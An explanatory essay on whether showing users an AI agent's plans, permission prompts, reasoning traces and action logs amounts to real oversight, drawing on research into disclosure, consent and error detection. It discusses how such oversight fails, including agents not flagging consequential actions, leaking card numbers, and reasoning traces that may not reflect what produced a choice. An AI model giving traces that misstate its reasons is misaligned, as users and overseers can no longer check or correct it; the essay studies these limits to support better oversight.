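# Does showing users an AI's plans and reasoning give them real oversight?

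## What are users shown, and what would count as oversight?

An AI agent pursues a user's goal by taking actions through tools such as a browser, files, email or payments. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also book it, and its mistakes can cost money or expose private data. Companies that sell agents have responded to this worry partly by showing users a plan to approve, reasoning to follow, requests to allow or refuse, and a record to review afterwards.

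When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users, "Most importantly, you're always in control" (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). The product would ask permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop the task at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) quote that passage as a neat statement of the common view that oversight means having a person in the loop, ready to prevent harm. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that such controls provide little oversight without a good deal else. OpenAI has since replaced the product with ChatGPT Work. Its help page, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, is more modest in tone, saying that users can review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions. The underlying idea is the same, and whether it works depends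 on what users see, when they see it and what they then do.

### One booking, four displays

Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to book and pay for a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, for under $1,500 in total. Products differ in what they show while the agent works. This account combines features of OpenAI's cloud browser, which ChatGPT Work runs on a remote computer, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser.

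The plan comes first, before the agent has done anything. In the manual mode that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and the approach it will follow, and the user clicks either "Approve plan" or "Make changes". Everything is still open. The user can rule out a booking site, add that the hotel must be refundable, or drop the whole thing, at the cost of a minute's typing. But there is also very little to judge yet. The agent has not found a flight, so there is no price, departure time or cancellation policy to object to. After approval the agent works on its own within the plan and comes back to the user before certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. (Claude in Chrome would never get as far as paying. Anthropic bars it from making purchases, whatever the user permits.)

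A permission prompt interrupts the work and asks the user to allow or refuse one action. The Lisbon booking could produce two kinds, which OpenAI treats separately. The first is for access to a website, and the user can choose to review every request, let ChatGPT vet the addresses, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. The second is for consequential actions, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives confirming a booking and making a payment as examples. A user who has let the agent onto the airline's site is still asked to confirm the ticket. An earlier version of that page told users that before confirming they should check the website and recipient, the dates and reservation details, any change in price, and the action itself.

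This prompt is the best-timed of the displays, because the agent has settled the details but nobody has paid, so refusing still costs nothing. However, the user can't tell from the prompt alone whether the agent passed over a better flight. Some prompts also let users approve some future actions in advance. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Allow low-risk actions" and, in some cases, "Always allow" alongside a plain yes or no.

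A reasoning trace is the text a model generates on the way to its answer or action. It appears as the model works, but many products show only a summary or a running commentary. OpenAI's 2025 announcement promised an on-screen narration of what ChatGPT was doing. A user who is watching might read that the agent has chosen a 6 a.m. departure to stay within budget, and step in before checkout. The user learns of the choice, and the reason for it, before the payment prompt appears. But the user has to be there to see it, and cloud browser tasks can continue after the user has closed the computer, pausing only for information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Even a user who is present may be unable to step in. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the tester sometimes couldn't take over when the agent requested it because the interface had frozen.

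The action log, the step-by-step record of what the agent did, remains after the task ends. Users can sometimes follow it live, but it is mostly useful afterwards. ChatGPT agent kept the chat, its browsing history and its screenshots until the user deleted them, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The compliance logs it supplied to organisations left out individual actions and the model's chain of thought. By the time our traveller opens the log, the airline has been paid. The log can still help the user cancel the hotel while that is free, or give better instructions next time. It can't do much about some of the harms discussed in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), such as a shopping agent leaking a credit card number. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether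 an action could be undone, as well as whether it matched their wishes and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

### From transparency to oversight

All of these displays provide transparency, in that they make information about the agent available, but oversight requires a person to use that information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when action is needed, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that definition, even a perfect log contributes nothing if nobody opens it, or if the traveller reads it on the plane and then forgets it.

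The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, sets a similar standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where it calls human involvement that doesn't improve outcomes a "symbolic gesture". Both documents are mostly about settings such as hospitals and public agencies, where an organisation can appoint an overseer and train them. Gaube and colleagues treat that appointment as part of oversight itself. Someone booking a holiday has had no training and became the overseer by clicking a button, so if anything they need more help from the displays.

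Showing users what an agent is doing does not necessarily let them control it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, uses a five-level scale of autonomy. At one end the user operates the agent, and at the other the user observes it with no means of getting involved. An agent at the observer end could display every click it makes, and its user would still be unable to change what it does.

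Passi and Singh break effective oversight into four components: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and where it tends to go wrong. Observation means seeing the agent's work and being able to interpret it, including the assumptions and intermediate steps behind the result. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by keeping the agent off certain sites or requiring a confirmation before it pays. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or reversing the agent before a small error grows, and it depends on the other components because the user has to be able to tell when to step in.

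In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes on control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Part of the reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their example of the difficulty is Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A user could observe all of this only in the weak sense that the log was available. Passi and Singh call oversight "nominal" when the user has the prompt or the button but lacks the conditions for acting on it.

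A permission prompt appears only if the system treats the action as one that needs permission. The European Data Protection Supervisor says it is a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand control to a person when something unusual comes up, since they often cannot reliably assess their own limits. If a travel-booking agent treats the choice of a non-refundable fare as a detail, the traveller may learn of it only at checkout, or not at all.

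Oversight also depends on the user. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely overlap with control, knowledge and observation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes self-control as acting autonomously and staying attentive. Self-control and the intention to oversee well are characteristics of the user, and someone booking at midnight who just wants to finish may fall short on both, however good the interface is.

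### Two tests

The displays have two jobs, and they need separate tests, because a display can do one of them and fail at the other.

The test for consent comes from medical ethics. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. In the second, it is an autonomous authorisation: a person intentionally authorises someone else to act, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from others' control. A click on "Approve plan" always meets the product's own rules, but the test here is the second, more demanding sense. Going along with a proposal doesn't meet it. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a patient who submits to a doctor's plan without calling on his own authority to permit it.

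Faden and Beauchamp's definition of informed consent does not require disclosure. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already understands can give informed consent without being told anything, so showing users more text does not in itself bring them closer to informed consent. Authorisation can also be broad. A traveller who knows roughly what the agent is like and tells it to book anything sensible under $1,500 may have consented to the result without reading anything more. Faden and Beauchamp were writing about medicine and research, so applying their definition to software stretches it. The legal or moral force of such an approval is a separate question.

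Correction is a different test from consent, because the user has to see the wrong detail, recognise that it is wrong and act in time. For example, an agent might book an overnight flight that leaves on 12 May and lands on the 13th, with a hotel room from the 12th. The traveller may look at the hotel date without realising that it's wrong, or may realise only in the taxi from the airport. This traveller could have read and understood the plan, and so passed the test for consent, and still pay for an empty room. Another might click through the plan without reading it and then notice the wrong date in the payment prompt.

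### Measuring what users catch

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. They propose studying it with signal detection theory, a standard framework for judgments made on uncertain evidence. This requires measuring a reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of real errors or harmful actions they catch, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs or safe actions they wrongly flag.

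Companies can most easily measure how often users click "allow", but this approval rate is neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. When most actions are safe, it can be high whether users review them well or badly. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user refuses 16 of the harmful requests and, by mistake, 4 of the safe ones. A careless user refuses 20 requests at random. Both approve 98% of the requests, but the careful user has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of about 0.4%, while the careless user can expect 2% on each because the refusals are unrelated to harm. A user who approved everything would be right 98% of the time without catching any harmful requests.

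Detection alone can mislead in the opposite direction, since a user who refuses everything catches every harmful action. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, accuracy mixes how well people can tell two situations apart with how cautious they are in responding. Signal detection theory separates these. If H is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, then the usual measure of sensitivity is

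d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the usual measure of response bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The careful user has a d′ of about 3.5 and the careless one a d′ of zero. A lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. A display that only makes people warier lowers c, which raises detection and false alarms together but does not change d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the reviewers, describes the corresponding possibilities for longer reasoning traces, which might make errors harder to catch or might simply make the reviewer reject more of everything, including correct work.

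Detection is itself the product of several steps, and losses add up quickly along the way. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent's errors all show up somewhere in its displays. The user sees the relevant display in 90% of cases, reads it in 50% of those, understands what it means in 60% of those, recognises the error in 50% of those, and acts in time in 80% of those. Then

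0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.11,

and the user corrects about 11% of the errors. No single step looks disastrous.

In this chain, making the display impossible to overlook would raise the share of errors corrected only from 11% to 12%. Getting users to read everything they saw would double it, to about 22%, which would still leave most errors uncorrected. Improving one step can also worsen another, since a fuller log may contain more of the errors but be read by fewer users. Experiments in which researchers seat people in front of a log and make sure they read it skip the first two steps. With these numbers, the researchers would report a detection rate of 30% for a display through which users at home would detect fewer than 14% of errors and correct fewer still.

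## Do people read and understand long mandated disclosures?

The 50% reading rate in that example was a made-up figure. For software licences and privacy policies, researchers have measured how many people open the document and how long they stay, and the real rate is usually far below half. Much of this work feeds a longer argument about mandated disclosure, meaning information that the law requires one party to give another before a decision. Lenders must state the cost of a loan, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and American police must tell suspects their rights. (Software licences and website terms are a borderline case. Statutes rarely demand them, but contract law generally expects customers to have had a chance to read them.)

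### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure as a whole is a mistake. They accept that information can help people decide, but they object to specialists giving everyone a standard package of information that a lawmaker chose in advance.

A mandated disclosure improves a decision only if the lawmaker, the discloser and the reader each do their part in turn. The lawmaker must identify a real problem, correctly judge that disclosure is a good way to address it, and say clearly what people need to know. The discloser must understand what the rule requires, collect the facts and present them clearly. The reader must notice the document, find the relevant part, understand it, and use it to make a decision they may not have wanted to make.

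The discloser's job is harder than it looks, as some of the article's best examples show. One US law requires about 6,600 colleges to publish yearly crime statistics for students and staff. Campus officers have to count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. The reports give totals instead of rates, so a large campus can look more dangerous than a small one. A college that encourages its students to report crimes can also look more dangerous. Drug regulators had similar trouble with the word "common". EU guidelines used it for side effects that occur in 1–10% of people taking a medicine, but patients took it to mean about 45% and doctors about 25%.

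Even a well-drafted document can contain more than anyone can take in, a problem Ben-Shahar and Schneider call overload. The warnings that US police read to suspects average only 96 words, but the psychologist Richard Rogers says people can probably process fewer than 75. Shortening a disclosure is also risky, because lawmakers have no good rule for what to leave out and may omit a fact that some readers need.

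The number of disclosures is also a problem, which the article calls accumulation. It gives the example of Chris Consumer, an imaginary man who reads every disclosure he meets on an ordinary day. He reads the label on his jam, the towing company's terms, a two-page form about his flu shot, and 3,350 words of conditions before he checks the sports scores. In the evening he falls asleep reading his mortgage papers.

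*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, experimented with new mortgage forms and produced a much better one, which did well in laboratory tests. But at an actual closing, borrowers receive it with at least 49 other forms, in a stack that can easily exceed 100 pages. Every form that lawmakers add takes up some of borrowers' limited attention, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total. Accumulation of forms is therefore harder to fix than overload within a single form, because improving one form does nothing about the rest.

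Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway, on this account, because it meets almost no political opposition. The government spends little, companies prefer it to stricter rules, and it appeals to believers in free markets and defenders of personal autonomy. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure fails, reformers usually conclude that it needed better wording or more content. After the subprime mortgage crisis, many of them again put disclosure at the centre of their proposals. Lawmakers add requirements after new scandals and rarely remove any.

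The explanation is persuasive, but it comes from advocates who picked evidence from dozens of fields to make a case, and that evidence doesn't fully support their verdict that disclosure "does not work". Several critics responded in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). The economist Ginger Zhe Jin valued the catalogue of pitfalls but doubted that it justified dismissing disclosure altogether, and others pointed to successes such as fuel economy standards. The claim that people don't read disclosures is better supported, because researchers have directly observed people skipping them.

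### How many people open the document?

Asking people whether they read the terms is close to useless. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) reports that anywhere from 1% to 65% of online users say they do, depending on the survey.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked 45,091 US households across the sites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The households belonged to a panel that had let a research company log every web page they visited. The sample left out companies that made customers agree to the licence at checkout, so opening the licence was always optional.

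In 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, shoppers opened the licence 55 times. The rate was higher when the researchers counted only more serious shoppers, but it never exceeded 0.17%, or about two in a thousand, under any definition. Half of the visits to a licence page lasted 29 seconds or less, while the average licence was 2,277 words long and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. Bakos and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2014, with 90 companies and 48,154 visitors, and again found one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

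Bakos and colleagues set out to test the theory that most people needn't read contracts as long as enough careful buyers do, because sellers will offer everyone better terms if those buyers walk away from bad ones. In a well-known worked example of the theory, a third of buyers are informed. They estimated that adding one customer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the licence. That would probably still be true with ten times as many readers, and perhaps with a hundred times as many. In this market at least, too few buyers read the licence to protect the others, although a company's concern for its reputation might still protect them.

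*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* followed 47,399 households across 81 software retailers and found that displaying the licence more prominently made people only about 0.36% more likely to view it. The people who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

Browsing records don't show whether a shopper already knew the terms from an earlier purchase, or what they would have done with an outrageous clause. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) designed an experiment that could address the second point. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could skip the privacy policy with a quick-join button, and 74% did. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which should have taken 16 minutes to read.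 Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less.

One clause in the terms gave NameDrop the user's first-born child as payment. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox*, users without children had until 2050 to have one. Another clause let the company share all their data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency. The researchers report that 98% of participants missed these clauses.

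To test whether undergraduates are unusually careless, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over (*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, 2022). Older people tend to express more concern about online privacy, and in one survey 65% of the over-50s said they read privacy policies. But in the experiment, 77.6% skipped the policy. The terms this time required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% of participants accepted them.

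The experiment can't establish as much as the kidney figure suggests. Participants were members of a paid survey panel, and the researchers had told them that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete the account afterwards. Someone who noticed the clause could have clicked "I agree" anyway, knowing that nobody would really take an organ. By the paper's estimates, reading both documents would have taken at least 42 minutes, and people finished the survey in 23 minutes on average. The skipping rates and reading times are better evidence than the acceptance rate. They agree with the software data but are much less extreme. About one in four people opened NameDrop's privacy policy, compared with one or two in a thousand for a software licence. Part of that gap may be due to NameDrop's screen, which offered reading the policy as one of two equally visible choices.

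A smaller study that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe suggests that presentation and length do matter. Of 64 people who saw only a checkbox and a link, almost 80% agreed without following the link. Another group saw a 451-word version of the policy on the page and looked at it for close to a minute. That is about half the time a typical adult would need to read it, but much more attention than studies of this kind usually find.

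### The cost of reading everything

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor asked what would happen if, once a year, Americans read the policy of every website they visited, as the system assumed. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and took 2,514 words as the typical length. At 250 words a minute, a policy that long takes about ten minutes to read.

The number of websites was harder to pin down, because the available figures were monthly. McDonald and Cranor started with 112 sites a month at home and 59 at work, multiplied by 12, and then reduced the totals to allow for repeat visits:

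(112 × 12 × 0.74) + (59 × 12 × 0.66) ≈ 1,462 sites a year

1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading every policy would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The total ranged from 181 to 304 hours a year, depending on the length of the policies and assumptions about browsing. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its table.) Skimming every policy would still take 154 hours a year, based on the roughly six minutes people took to find a company's street address in a policy.

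A more recent review of 190 studies, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch use for their own estimates, found that adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. The same calculation gives about 350 hours a year at the slowest of those speeds and about 204 at the fastest. The count of websites is less reliable than the reading speed. McDonald and Cranor calculated the allowance for repeat visits from weekly and monthly figures and applied it to a whole year, so the true total is lower if people mostly return to the same sites each month. But it would have to be far lower before reading every policy was a sensible use of anyone's time.

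Low reading rates may reflect laziness, but they may equally reflect a reasonable decision by people who expect the terms to be ordinary, know they can't negotiate, and have other things to do. Some of the software data fit the second explanation. Shoppers were more likely to open the licence when the company was small or the product was free and therefore slightly suspicious, so the few who read it seem to have done so when it was more likely to be useful. Participants in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016) gave similar reasons. One called it a hassle to face so many boring pages when the site itself offers "something much more interesting".

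Why people skip a disclosure matters less for oversight than it might seem, because a shopper who hasn't read a licence can't catch a bad clause in it. This is true even of a shopper who skips the licence because they trust a well-known company, though they may be acting rationally and may even have authorised the deal in the broad sense that Faden and Beauchamp allow.

### Reading without understanding

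Medical consent is a better test of understanding, because a patient facing surgery has a strong reason to pay attention and usually has someone in the room to explain. Yet Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite evidence that patients who answer simple questions immediately after a thorough explanation commonly get only a third to a half of them right. In a large study they cite of women with breast cancer, fewer than half understood the survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood the chance of recurrence, although they considered both important and had consulted a variety of sources.

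In a 2001 survey of people who had joined cancer trials, many did not realise that the treatment was unproven, that it might carry extra risk, or that they might get no medical benefit. They missed these basic facts even though an ethics board must approve the wording of consent forms in advance, and even though the participants had taken time over the decision and talked it through with family or friends.

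Most such studies test people after the event, so poor recall is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it looks. A patient may have understood a risk well enough to weigh it, then forgotten the figure a few days later. Good recall can also mislead, because a patient can repeat a sentence without grasping what it means for them. The studies do show that people's own sense of being informed is a bad guide to what they know. One review found that patients were usually satisfied with the information they had received, though they often remembered little of it. Rogers tested college students who said they knew their rights on arrest, and 95.6% wrongly believed that any confession would cancel their right to a lawyer.

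Simpler wording helps, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider are reluctant to give it much credit. When Rogers asked detainees to paraphrase police warnings straight after hearing them, 38.5% showed good comprehension of versions written below a sixth-grade reading level, compared with 20.5% for versions at an eighth- to tenth-grade level. Even with the simpler versions, more than 60% of people lacked a good grasp of a short, plain text about their own arrest. In a study of genetic risk, more than three times as many women judged the risks correctly when shown rates instead of proportions, but many understood neither.

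Intensive teaching also has limits. One research team tried to teach patients how their health plans paid doctors, since some arrangements reward doctors for providing less care. The team mailed patients the information, followed up by telephone, quizzed them and repeated the points they had missed. Patients learned a great deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly, and no clinic or company would go to that much trouble for an ordinary customer.

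This evidence suggests that better writing and formats help a substantial number of confused readers understand disclosures, but seldom get nearly everyone to understand them. A safeguard that depends on every reader understanding the text will keep failing some of them, however good the text is.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off, whereas the failures described so far leave them roughly where they started, apart from the time they lost. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people make estimates with the help of advisers who had a better view of what was being estimated. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate.

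Ben-Shahar and Schneider relay two explanations from that paper. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice has a strategic reason to inflate it. Disclosure may also give the adviser a "moral license" to exaggerate, since the client has been warned. According to the paper, the effect could also run the other way, with advisers becoming more careful because they fear that clients will ignore extreme advice. Later experiments have produced mixed results, so the finding is best treated as a risk of disclosure, not its usual effect. The setting was also artificial, and real advisers may have reputations to protect and clients who return.

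People can also misread the warning. In one study of medical research, some participants took an investigator's financial stake as a good sign, because they thought the investigator would want the study done well. A company that writes its own disclosure can encourage this misreading. When US health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the arrangement might affect treatment. More often they presented it as a reward for better care.

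## When does disclosure work, and does the evidence carry over to AI agents?

The US health plans that described doctors' incentives as a reward for better care were able to choose their own wording. Restaurant owners in Los Angeles County could not choose how their hygiene was described once the county began issuing grades in 1998, on a standard card for the front window. The grade cards are probably the most celebrated success in the research on disclosure, although later work found that they achieved considerably less than first thought.

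### Letter grades for restaurants

County inspectors had scored kitchens for years before restaurants had to show diners the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for the cards. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. (Jin is also one of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critics.) They combined every inspection result from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' quarterly revenue and with hospital admissions.

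Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that people cited the illness estimate in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

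Ho and colleagues also showed that the figure doesn't hold up. The original estimate depends on comparing two changes:

effect = (LA after − LA before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

Each term is an average of the logarithm of hospital admissions. Jin and Leslie added a second comparison, with digestive illnesses not caused by food. The calculation isolates the effect of the cards only if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state. But a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling from a peak in about 1994. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

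In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They reported that the decline is pronounced compared with central and northern California but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Such a spillover is possible, but it can't explain a fall that began years before the rules existed.

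Without the illness result, the finding about inspection scores is also weaker. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors get more lenient, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to tell which had happened. The revenue finding is more secure, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it and had no evidence against it. Diners apparently saw the cards and some acted on them, but it is much less clear that anyone avoided food poisoning as a result.

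Grades can also lose their meaning. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections across ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly all restaurants received an A. In New York, Ho found that a good score did not meaningfully predict later cleanliness, so customers who understood the grade still learned very little about the kitchen. Ho also found that the city's grading system drew inspectors away from serious hazards to settle disputes about grades.

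### Warnings and cost summaries

Field tests of other short disclosures have mostly found modest gains. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. They fell by a further 9% after the researchers added an alert for low scorers only. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

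Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, review several tests of disclosure involving money. In one, some older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan received a letter comparing what each plan would cost them personally. Of the recipients, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of a comparison group, and the letter lowered predicted costs by about $100 a year on average. In another, payday lenders were already telling borrowers the annual interest rate, typically around 450%, and researchers added various comparisons with other kinds of loan. The most effective comparison showed the cost in dollars next to the cost of credit card debt, but it had only a modest and marginally significant effect on borrowing.

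Credit card statements in the US must show how much interest a customer would save by clearing the balance within 36 months instead of making minimum payments. About 3 million borrowers changed their behaviour and saved about $24 a year each. This benefit was small, and other tests found even smaller ones. In a large field experiment described by MIT Sloan, disclosures comparing a product with its competitors had minimal impact. The researchers think this is because people have learned to ignore fine print.

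Loewenstein and colleagues are strong proponents of disclosure, and Sunstein promoted it as a White House official, so their caution deserves some weight. They also warn that studies of hypothetical choices probably overstate people's reactions, because saying you will protect yourself is easier than doing it, and a disclosure stands out more in a study than in ordinary life.

### What the successes have in common

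Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies and assessed eight of them in detail, rating three as highly effective. They argue that information changes decisions when it fits into the way people already make them. It must help people get something they want, reach them in a usable form when and where they choose, and be easy to understand. A letter grade in a restaurant window does all of this at almost no cost to the diner. (Their confidence in restaurant grades rests on the Los Angeles study, so it isn't independent support for it.)

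The failures in their collection show that brevity alone is not enough. US employers must give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. The notice is short, clear and obviously important to the workers, but it arrives long after the employer has decided, and workers can seldom change the outcome. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 were even shorter, but they failed because people didn't know what the threat was or what to do about it. For example, the official advice for one level was to be alert to suspicious activity.

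Workers exposed to hazardous chemicals face both problems. One study found that they could understand only about 60% of the information on the safety sheets that employers must post. Even workers who understand a sheet may find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

Small details of presentation can determine whether people use a disclosure. For several years, *US News & World Report* listed its top 25 universities in order of rank and the next 25 alphabetically, with the rank printed beside each name. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a change in rank made no difference to universities in the alphabetical group until the magazine began listing all 50 in order. Readers had the same information in both formats, but they would not do the small amount of work needed to sort the alphabetical list by rank. Even a short delay or distraction between a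 disclosure and the decision it concerns can greatly reduce the disclosure's effect.

### How firms improve when few customers read

A disclosure can help people who never look at it if it changes what companies sell. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls disclosures that work this way "dynamic", and says Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that disclosure almost never works is "far too broad". Studies of whether customers read or understand a document don't measure this benefit.

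Disclosure can work through intermediaries. US banks must publish data on their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers consult the figures when choosing a lender, but economists, regulators and community groups used them to document racial discrimination, and advocacy groups then pressed banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. According to Fung and colleagues, banks paid most attention when they wanted to merge, because they then had to satisfy community lending requirements. Bakos and colleagues found far too few readers of software licences to discipline sellers, but fewer readers may be needed when one of them can publicise a bad term or bring a case to a regulator.

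Companies may also act before anyone complains. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution before the press and public responded to their pollution figures, and water agencies that behaved similarly. Some executives who had to sign their company's pollution report said it made them focus on the total for the first time. Loewenstein and colleagues call this a "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heartbeat. They suspect companies overestimate how closely customers are looking, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal.

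The best evidence that disclosure changes companies' behaviour comes from cases where customers barely reacted. Shoppers responded only weakly to energy labels on appliances, but in the European Union so many appliances reached an A rating that regulators had to create A+ and A++. Fast-food chains in places with calorie-labelling laws added healthier main dishes, but the average calorie content of their main dishes changed no differently from that of chains elsewhere. Loewenstein and colleagues wonder whether the effect will last once companies realise how few people are paying attention.

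Publicity can also give companies bad incentives. Journalists judged how dangerous a factory was by how many pounds of toxic chemicals it released, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their emissions instead of the harm. Hospitals that must publish some of their safety results may turn away high-risk patients. Intermediaries can help only if the published measure is reasonably close to what people care about.

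### How agent displays resemble disclosures

Agents' displays share many of the features that make disclosures hard to use. The Magentic-One log was more than three times as long as the average software licence in Bakos and colleagues' study. At 250 words a minute, a user would need about 29 minutes to read it and check the answer to a trivia question. People use agents largely to save time, so a display that takes half an hour to read defeats much of the purpose.

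Prompts and logs also accumulate. Someone who gives an agent several tasks a day gets a new set for each, in addition to the existing cookie notices and consent forms. The agent's user is better off than a mortgage borrower in this respect, because a single company can reduce how often its agent asks for permission.

Unfamiliar content is a bigger problem in some tasks than in others. Most travellers can judge a departure time, but many would struggle to judge a request to run a command on their computer or give a connected app broader access to their files.

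The company that makes an agent also designs the displays of its plans and reasoning. It has reasons to want users to approve those plans, because approval lets the agent finish the task and people will abandon a product that keeps stopping. In Los Angeles, the county inspected restaurant kitchens, awarded the grades and set the design of the grade cards. An agent's maker is more like a restaurant that grades itself on a card it designed. Its interests partly match the user's, though, since it also loses customers when its agent books the wrong hotel.

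### Where the analogy breaks down

An agent's plan should be more worthwhile to read than a software licence. It concerns a goal the user chose, so the user already has much of the knowledge needed to judge it. Leslie, Jin's co-author, cautioned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that letter grades would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care at any price. A plan for one person's trip to Lisbon avoids this difficulty because it only has to suit that person.

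The user can also edit the plan, which nobody can do with a website's terms, and can ask the agent why it ruled out a later flight. Plans and payment prompts arrive while the booking can still be changed, unlike the notice of a plant closure. These differences give good reason to expect that more people will read a short plan than open a software licence.

An agent's displays are also less dependable than an ordinary disclosure. A seller's contract can bind the seller even if the buyer never reads it, whereas an agent's plan is mainly a forecast. Software can confine the agent to the approved websites, but if a flight is sold out, the agent may still choose a bad alternative. The user's approval of the original plan doesn't cover that choice in any detail.

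A deeper problem with reasoning traces is that users generally can't verify them. In their review, Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish verifiable information, such as the calories in a burger, from unverifiable information, such as a doctor's sincere opinion that a patient should join a clinical trial. Requiring people to disclose unverifiable information does little good because nobody can check it. Users can, at least in principle, verify the amount on a payment prompt, but they generally can't verify an agent's stated reason for picking a hotel. The trace may not reflect what produced the choice, so a user who reads it carefully could end up checking the wrong thing.

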